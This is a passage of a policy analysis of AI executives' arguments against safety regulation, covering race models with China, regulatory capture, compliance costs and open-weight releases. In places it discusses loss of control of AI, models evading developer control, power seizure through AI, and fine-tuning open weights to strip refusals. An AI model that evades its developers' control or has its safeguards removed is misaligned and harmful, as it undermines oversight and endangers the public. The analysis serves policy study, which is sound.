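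If all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leading team can be. The second team can either accept defeat, which it values at the leader's safety level multiplied by one minus the enmity, or lower its own safety enough to overtake. The two choices are equally good when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. A team that is 0.3 ahead can therefore keep its safety level as high as 0.3 at full enmity, or 0.6 at half enmity, before the second team does better by overtaking.

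With two teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster at full enmity and 42 percent at half. With five teams at full enmity, the chance is 83 percent. These figures are not forecasts, but it is informative that the risk rises with enmity and with the number of teams. The opponents of rules are right that a longer lead makes more safety possible, but in the model a lead reduces the risk only if the team spends it on safety.

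American companies also race each other, however far behind China is, and a law that binds them all removes some of that pressure. An executive who wants to keep the national lead but opposes any law that would give up some of it for safety loses the main benefit the lead could provide.

Roussel and colleagues update the model for two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. A state that is well ahead may even do best to pause while the other keeps racing, because it expects to win anyway. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without an agreement. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a call to prohibit superintelligence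 until it is safe, but their model also provides some support for their opponents, because racing is hardest to avoid when the gap is narrow. Altman and OpenAI both said the gap was narrow.

### Does a race for superintelligence defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues against racing by examining what else would follow from them.

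If China expected to lose the race, it would have strong reason to stop the American project before it finished, by sabotage, cyberattack or even a limited military strike. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to see what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could still win. If China didn't see the stakes, there would be no need to race. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centers. And if China thinks it can still win, the race is too close to leave the United States spare time for safety.

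The danger of losing control of AI also grows, because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can keep up, which leaves little time to adapt the methods of control. Finally, a system that could overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same power over their own country, so even a successful American project might destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

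Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. Their example gives each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit the game they describe.) With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it is more than 11 percent confident that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need to be more than 50 percent confident. Imperfect inspections may therefore be enough, but only if both governments think a race would be far worse than mutual restraint.

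The paper includes an example that favors racing. In it, America believes that if it races, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence, and that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If America regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it should race, since 10 is less than 20. But someone who thinks Chinese dominance is half as bad as extinction has no reason to prefer racing at these odds, unless Chinese developers are also likely to lose control.

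Verification is the weakest part of the case. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, but they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make inspection harder. Since then, Kaplan has disclosed how much Anthropic achieved in 2026 with training runs below 10^26 operations. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, concede that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles. In the 2013 model, teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so inspectors would need to confirm that a country is keeping its promise without revealing exactly how far ahead it is.

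Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to an all-out race to superintelligence. They don't object to keeping a general technological advantage, and they think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to work. Someone could accept their argument and still worry that a particular American law would give up too much of that advantage.

### What to do about China instead

Export controls are the obvious alternative for an executive who rejects a safety rule because of China. They slow China without slowing American developers, and Amodei credits them with much of the American lead. He wants Congress to tighten the controls, and he wants democracies to share chips with each other while denying those chips to adversaries. OpenAI's 2025 submission also supported export controls, though its plan for testing was purely voluntary. Huang called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, and Nvidia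 loses sales because of them.

But export controls can't replace a safety rule. In the two-country example, halving China's chance of leading from 20 to 10 percent lowers the total risk from 12 to 11 percent. The safety rule alone lowers it to 9.6 percent if China's chance of leading stays at 20 percent, and the two together lower it to 8.3 percent. The rule does more because American AI accounted for 8 of the original 12 percentage points.

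A verified agreement would reduce the danger on both sides. If it cut each country's risk by three tenths, to 7 and 14 percent, the total would fall to 8.4 percent with no change in who leads. But export controls may make such an agreement harder to get. Asked about Amodei's warning of a Chinese lead, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance. Amodei hopes to make his coalition of democracies so attractive that other countries eventually meet its standards. Beijing might instead demand chips in exchange for restraint, and an American government would then have to choose how much of its lead to give up for safety.

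The argument about China is consistent with a ten percent estimate of catastrophic risk if a Chinese lead would be several times more dangerous than an American one and the rule would shorten America's lead by months for a small gain in safety. It can justify opposing a long pause that only America observes, but not opposing transparency laws, security requirements or tests that take a few weeks. It is weakest when the feared catastrophe is loss of control, because an AI that nobody can control is just as dangerous if Americans build it.

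## Do safety rules mainly protect the largest companies?

The executives' fourth reason for opposing binding safety rules is regulatory capture. Many people in the United States suspect American AI companies of wanting safety laws to keep their lead over smaller rivals. The Global Times had a similar suspicion about China, that the companies wanted a slowdown to stay ahead of it.

### Stigler's theory, and what others added

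George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask the state for money, control over who may enter the market, restraints on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually prefer control over entry to money, because money would attract new firms that would take a share of it. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

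Voters tolerate this because each of them loses too little to make it worth learning about. The industry has a lot at stake, and it can offer political parties the votes and resources they need.

Stigler is an awkward source to cite for the claim that regulation crushes small firms, because he thought they had more influence under regulation than in an open market, since politicians count votes as well as output. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

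Later writers described the two mechanisms that dominate the argument about AI. One is the fixed cost of compliance. The economist Sam Peltzman observed that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe far better than small innovators, and that the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 drove many small banks out of business (Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022)). Peltzman accepted that such rules may still do more good than harm. The other mechanism is expertise. Officials who know they don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that in AI those people work for dominant companies with interests of their own.

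### Who makes the charge

Among executives, Jensen Huang has made this accusation most bluntly. In September 2026 he told CBS News that predictions of doom from the people building AI made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He also said he didn't know what their motives were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His inference is weak, because other people could sincerely believe warnings that he finds unbelievable.

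Yann LeCun has made the accusation for longer. In October 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He repeated the accusation in November 2025, around the time he left Meta. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, and a senator had responded by calling for regulation.

The best-known version of this argument from an investor is Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, borrowed the story of the Baptists, who sincerely believed in Prohibition, and the bootleggers, who made money from it. He cast AI chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers.

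David Sacks is a venture capitalist and official who has advised President Trump on AI. In July 2026, while objecting to attempts to restrict Chinese open-weight models, he said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). In September he called the industry a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI.

These accusers all have financial interests too, so if a financial motive were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit both sides. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown, Meta has released open-weight models, and Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in startups.

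Some critics distrust the companies but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and that outside monitors need to be backed by government penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't get to design.

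### The fight over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks replied within a day that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He objected to its compute threshold of 10^25 training operations. EconoTimes reported that on 30 November he said leading models use about a hundred times as much, roughly 10^27, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

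However, the gap is less than tenfold for most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to the training figures Kaplan disclosed four days later. A threshold of 10^27 would exempt most of what Anthropic released that year, so it would be poorly suited to stopping the company from favouring itself.

Sacks is right that a startup can afford a training run of 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^25 operations take roughly seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million.

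But the threshold is only half of the test in Anthropic's June framework, which the company says the bill represents. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's proposals have become more generous to small companies. In 2025 it suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million (Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*).

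Most of the laws and proposals have some test of size as well as computing:

| Rule | Training operations | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 | Model cost more than $100 million to train |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025 | 10^26 | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
| SB 53, in force | 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue, for the full duties |
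| EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | None |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |

Amodei cited such exemptions in a 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, who had said that many serious people in Silicon Valley believed the charge. Amodei wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. This is slightly overstated, because a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must still publish a short report and notify the state of serious incidents.

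Sacks did say "eventually", and he has a point. Computing gets cheaper, and more companies will earn $500 million from AI. The coding startup Cursor passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 and has built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 by training it further. If a law counted the computing used to train the original model, as SB 53 does, it could cover a company like Cursor that hasn't trained a frontier model from scratch. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year, but this would help only if the agency changed them.

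For someone with a high estimate of the risk, though, the exemption is a bigger worry. A company with $300 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt from Anthropic's framework, yet it could afford six training runs of 10^26 operations. The size test protects competition by exempting smaller companies, but this leaves a gap in safety. A threshold based on capabilities, which the framework suggests may become necessary, could close that gap.

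### What would compliance cost?

There are few published estimates of compliance costs for frontier models. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system for a high-risk AI product would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That would be a noticeable expense for a small software company, but even the higher figure is only about a quarter of one percent of the cost of a $140 million training run.

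Frontier rules require more than a quality system. Suppose that complying with a transparency law takes ten full-time specialists, that complying with a law that also requires outside testing takes forty, and that each specialist costs $500,000 a year. These numbers are guesses, but they are probably not too low, because the leading developers already do much of this work.

| Developer's yearly AI budget | Transparency law, $5 million | Testing law, $20 million |
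|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 100% |
| $140 million | 3.6% | 14% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.2% |

So the mechanism Peltzman described is real. A testing law that applied to everyone would ruin the company in the first row and barely affect the one in the last. There is good evidence that broad rules favor large companies in this way. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, studied the European data protection law that took effect in 2018. Websites cut the number of technology vendors they used by 15 percent, and concentration among the vendors rose by 17 percent, which benefited Google.

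That law applied to companies of nearly every size. If a law exempted companies below $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, the first two rows of the table would no longer apply. A growing company might still avoid crossing the threshold, or sell itself to a larger one just before reaching it. A legislature could reduce that incentive by phasing in the duties over several company sizes.

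### Which large companies wanted the rules?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. One would expect large companies to support safety laws if those laws protected them. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured stricter state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

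This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest companies write safety rules simply to keep others out. But one company could still benefit from a rule that hurts the industry as a whole. Anthropic, for example, may expect to comply more cheaply than its rivals because it already has the staff and procedures. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage.

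Companies also want laws for reasons that have little to do with competitors. They can plan around a statute much more easily than around an official's sudden order. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown on AI worse than anything Biden had proposed.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to exempt the leading companies from antitrust law so that they could discuss a coordinated slowdown. This request is the part of his programme that looks most like Stigler's theory, but it is not a safety rule. In a Bloomberg interview reported by 凤凰网, Sacks answered that making a product safe is a basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with it. Huang said the companies were "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have".

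Critics are right to be suspicious of agreements among AI companies to slow down. Competitors that agree to release products more slowly save on research and can sell their existing products for longer, which is why antitrust law treats such agreements harshly. Amodei replies that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the best models and leave everyone else free to catch up. A normal cartel tries to keep those competitors out. Still, the public would have to trust the companies to discuss only safety. It would be safer for a government agency to set the limits itself, or at least to attend the talks and forbid any mention of prices or customers.

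### Capture that weakens the rules

Researchers who study industry influence over AI policy mostly worry about the opposite of what Andreessen described. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. As channels of industry influence, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews don't measure how often capture has the effects they feared.

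*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies also use their own safety work, such as evaluations and alignment techniques, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. On this view, a company that talks constantly about safety may be trying to avoid a law rather than obtain one.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's leaked bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws, and developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on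 the results.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The word "imminent" matters much more than the figure of 50 casualties, which attracted the headlines but is a low bar for anyone worried about extinction. A model that is quietly becoming harder to control may not pose an imminent risk until it is too late to act. The June framework had counted automated AI research among the four risks, but the draft left it out of the grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic promised a revision, and six weeks after the leak Amodei publicly asked for a power to halt training.

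OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint is similarly one-sided. The Institute for Security and Technology found that it specified how the new federal system would override state law in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would depend on.

### When capture matters at ten percent

A rule can reduce risk even if a company would profit from it. For example, smoke alarms work even though their manufacturers have an obvious reason to support laws requiring them.

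A safety law can be worth having even if it greatly enriches the largest companies. Suppose a law let the leading companies overcharge Americans by $1,000 each, or about $340 billion in total, every year for ten years. By the measure used earlier, that cost of $10,000 a person breaks even if the law removes one hundredth of a 10 percent risk. If the risk were only 0.1 percent, the law would have to remove all of it to break even. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent therefore can't reject a law just because it enriches Anthropic, although someone who thinks the risk is negligible can.

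For someone who estimates a high risk of catastrophe, the charge that safety rules protect the largest companies is serious if those companies have weakened the rules until they do little to reduce the risk. Even a weak law is usually better than none, unless it replaces a stronger one. Suppose state laws together reduce a 10 percent risk to 9.5 percent, and a federal law written by the industry overrides them but reduces the risk only to 9.8 percent. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the difference is 24 million expected deaths.

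A rule that concentrates dangerous power is also a serious problem, though reducing competition could either lower or raise the risk. Fewer competitors may make the race less intense and safer, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But a company without close rivals is harder to restrain, and its leaders might use a decisively powerful AI to take control of a country. If a rule removes two percentage points of risk by making models safer but adds three by making such a takeover more likely, it increases the overall risk. Amodei agrees that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributes this to the advantage of having the most computing power, which exists with or without regulation. If he is right, rejecting safety rules would not prevent most of that concentration.

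*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could fall under the influence of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies who want to keep AI out of their own fields. The executives rarely mention this danger. Such influence would mostly delay useful products, without making anyone safer from a catastrophe. A law can limit it by confining the regulator to a short list of catastrophic risks.

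### Rules that are harder to capture

In most other cases, the risk of capture is a reason to design a rule differently. Exemptions deal with the fixed costs. Anthropic's June framework contained better proposals for evaluators than its October draft: a common fund to pay them, public ratings of their rigour, random assignment to developers, and a waiting period before they can take jobs in the industry. These measures would also make officials less dependent on the companies' own experts, especially if the government built up its own staff of evaluators.

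Requiring companies to publish the draft legislation they give to lawmakers would also help. American lobbyists have to report whom they work for, what they are paid and which issues they raise, but they don't have to publish the bills they draft. The public learned what Anthropic was proposing only because somebody leaked it, and the company agreed to changes within days. A publication requirement would make such corrections routine.

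Sacks, one of those who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, has partly described an alternative. In September he said he would accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent of every AI company. An executive who believes there is a ten percent risk of catastrophe could make the same objection to Anthropic's draft, but would also need to ask for a power to stop a model before the danger is imminent.

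## Would rules damage open models and research?

The executives' fifth reason is that strict duties would make it impossible to release open-weight models lawfully, and that this would hurt the startups and researchers who depend on them. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, it no longer controls the model, so a power to stop the model is no longer useful.

Some duties really do fit open models badly:

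| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and test results | Possible | Possible |
| Report incidents | The developer can search its own logs | The developer learns only what others tell it |
| Turn away dangerous users | Possible | Impossible |
| Repair a flaw | One update reaches everyone | Old copies keep the flaw |
| Shut the model down | Possible | Possible only for the developer's own copies |

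Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A useful safety test therefore has to measure what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves, but they have to do it before release.

### The shutdown and derivative-model clauses of SB 1047

In the summer of 2024, Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, wrote to Senator Wiener that SB 1047 placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). On 6 August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would force developers to build a "kill switch" into every large model. Li thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might be deleted, and that universities would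 suffer most because they have so little data and computing power of their own. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. They feared that fewer companies would release open models and thought the exemptions would protect such models only in the near term, according to CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill.

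Li's complaint about the kill switch was out of date. An early version of the bill defined a full shutdown to include copies held by any operator of a large computing cluster, which might have covered a startup running its own modified copy on rented machines. An exception for openly licensed models was hard to interpret. Committee amendments in June limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, and according to that month's California State Assembly analysis, downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) later listed the kill switch among the provisions opponents had misrepresented.

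The objection to the clause on derivative models was much stronger. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that neither their model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for any version that someone else had fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of what it took to train the smallest covered model. The Assembly's analysts doubted that anyone could meet this duty. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, whereas OpenAI said a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the training data. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that developers might be able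 to comply only by withholding the weights.

In August Wiener softened the clause. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains that "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" and that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model had no duties under the bill.

That last change protected the people who modify models, but not the companies that release them. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that the original developer remained responsible for modifications costing less than $10 million. Stripping out safeguards costs far less than that, so Meta still had to worry about it. Meta no longer had to guarantee what strangers would do with its models, but it still had to take reasonable care over it.

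Mowshowitz answered this complaint bluntly: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." This is persuasive if the model could help someone cause mass deaths. It is less persuasive for a costly cyberattack, which the bill also counted as a critical harm, because a model that helps attackers might help defenders more. Understanding AI found it unclear whether a company could have used that benefit to defend itself in court. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers answer for derivatives, so none of these objections applies to it.

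### What the Nvidia-led letter asks for

The most prominent recent defence of open models is Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Its first 25 signers included Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter never mentions China but came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

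The signers argue that when weights are public, a broad community can examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that no outsider can detect. This is true, and much of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from open models. But the letter's comparison with open-source software is only partly valid, because nobody can yet read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line. Releasing a corrected model also doesn't fix the copies already in use.

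On security, the letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that having only a few closed models creates single points of failure. Defenders do need such models, but a developer can give them access without giving everyone access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The economic argument for open weights is that they lower prices, reduce customers' dependence on one supplier, and let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own. In the inequality used throughout this report, C, the cost of a rule, includes any of these benefits the rule would take away. The benefits are large for ordinary business uses, which rarely need the most capable model.

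The letter then asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". It concedes that released weights "are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet it doesn't specify what capability would make a restriction stop being premature, and it calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Restrictions that wait for demonstrated harm would come too late for a product that nobody can recall, because thousands of people may already have copies.

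The letter had 235 signers by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI had signed within days, but Anthropic had not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, so signing committed them to very little. A company can defend the open release of weaker models while keeping its best ones closed without contradicting itself, and a law could make the same distinction.

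### Harm compared with what?

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds no danger if any library has a book on it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as the extra harm that an open model enables beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst who wants to estimate it works through six steps:

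1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out steps for assessing how much risk open models add, and found that few of the studies it reviewed had followed them. Research on biological weapons, for example, often failed to compare a model's answers with what was already on the internet. The paper then applied the steps to two threats. It found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, and that good defences were hard to identify. It judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws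 to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

Amendments to SB 1047 in August 2024 added a version of this test. A developer would have been liable only for harm that its model caused or "materially enabled", and so not for an attack that would have been just as easy without it. Meta and the bill's supporters were therefore closer on this point than their public statements suggest.

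The method works well for judging one model, but it can mislead over a long series of releases, because each open model becomes an existing tool for the next comparison. Suppose every release makes a certain attack 20 percent likelier than the release before. Each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the attack is about six times as likely. A regulator can avoid this by fixing the baseline at, say, what people could do in 2024. The method is also little help in assessing loss of control, since no older tool does what a runaway AI would do.

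The judgment about software flaws quickly became outdated. In her 2024 letter against SB 1047, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, Representative Lofgren cited federal advice to monitor open weights for new risks but not to restrict them "at this time." Open models were then well behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in November 2024 and, using a different measure, at about three months in October 2025.

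By September 2026, an open-weight model reportedly had the kind of dangerous capability a monitor would look for. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American frontier developer had found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without help, about as well as Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. A few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model. The report also describes breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

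This evidence has weak points. The comparison with Mythos Preview came from a competitor, and the Korean breaches show that an attacker used an open model, but not that the attack would have failed without one. The report says that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead no longer holds in cybersecurity, but the lag in its own example is five months, which is hardly different. The change is that this lag now separates a model that its developer was afraid to release from one that anybody can download.

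### American companies and Chinese weights

The report with the Zhipu example, by Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, is mainly about American dependence on China. They found that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one built into a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

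The chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models to the use of Huawei equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

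These findings support the letter's claim that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. If American companies stopped publishing weights, Airbnb would probably keep using Qwen. But the chairmen's point about safeguards applies to any open model. Removing the safeguards from an American model as capable as Zhipu's would be just as cheap, so the chairmen's American alternative also needs a limit on capability. Companies could still use it for customer service and food delivery, which don't require a model that can attack a bank.

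### What a ten percent estimate implies

People who say that rules would damage "research" often conflate publishing papers with publishing model weights. Someone who reads a paper on a training method or a safety flaw still needs chips and data to build a model, while someone who downloads the weights has the finished model. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 stopped anyone from publishing a paper or put duties on a student who downloads a model to study it, so the real worry is that researchers will have fewer strong models to download.

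Someone with a high estimate of catastrophic risk should count damage to open research as an added risk as well as a loss, because some of the lost work would be safety research. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, with two percentage points coming from people who misuse downloaded models and eight from developers who lose control of their own. A ban on publishing the most capable weights that prevented half of the misuse would remove one point. But if the ban also hindered outside safety research enough to raise the risk of losing control from eight points to nine, the total risk would still be 10 percent.

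That would be a very large effect. Outsiders can do much of their work on open models somewhat below the frontier. They can also study the strongest models on secure machines without those models being published, although today they need the developer's permission. An executive who opposes the ban to protect safety research could ask for a law that gives qualified researchers this access.

Openness might also prevent a catastrophe in which a few people use AI to seize power, because their opponents would have capable models too. This is probably the best argument for openness if one accepts a high estimate of catastrophic risk. But whoever owns the most chips can run far more copies of the same model, so public weights narrow the gap in power without closing it.

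These benefits must be weighed against the fact that release is permanent. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it a month later, and users will have lost only a month of free access, but the company cannot undo a release. This matters little for a model far below any dangerous capability, but it matters more than almost anything else for a model close to one, especially in biology.

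Foreign models limit what an American rule can do. Once Zhipu has published a model's weights, keeping an equally capable American model closed removes little risk. A rule on publication is therefore most useful for models clearly more capable than anything people can already download. Even then, it may only delay the risk by the few months a Chinese developer needs to catch up, though banks can repair a lot of software in five months if they know what is coming.

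A person who puts the risk at ten percent can thus consistently oppose duties on all open models, or a duty to control copies that nobody can control. That person would find it much harder to consistently oppose testing the few most capable models, with their safeguards removed, before anyone publishes the weights.

### Meta's own line

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open models in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. He wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars by sharing its data center designs, and that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta had trained the model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half of SB 1047's threshold, so the bill would not have covered it but might have covered Meta's later models.

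Even then, Zuckerberg's commitment to open models had a limit. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop opening its models if their capabilities changed so much that release became irresponsible. He gave this limit more prominence in July 2025, writing in an essay on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark without its weights but said it hoped to open later versions. Three months later it signed the letter against premature restrictions.

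Meta can defend other companies' right to publish weights while keeping its own closed, and competition may explain its change of practice just as well as safety does. But Zuckerberg has accepted since 2024 that some models could be too dangerous to publish, and he wants Meta to decide which ones. Leaving that decision to Meta is hard to justify if the chance of catastrophe is ten percent, because a mistaken release would endanger everyone.

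## Are market incentives and existing law enough?

Zuckerberg wants Meta to judge its own models. His position depends on the executives' sixth reason, that customers, reputation and the courts already make companies careful. He and Huang both made this argument on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

### What Huang and Zuckerberg said

Huang told the Dreamforce conference, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," Stanciuc reported. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang said a company should stop and fix a product it finds unsafe, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

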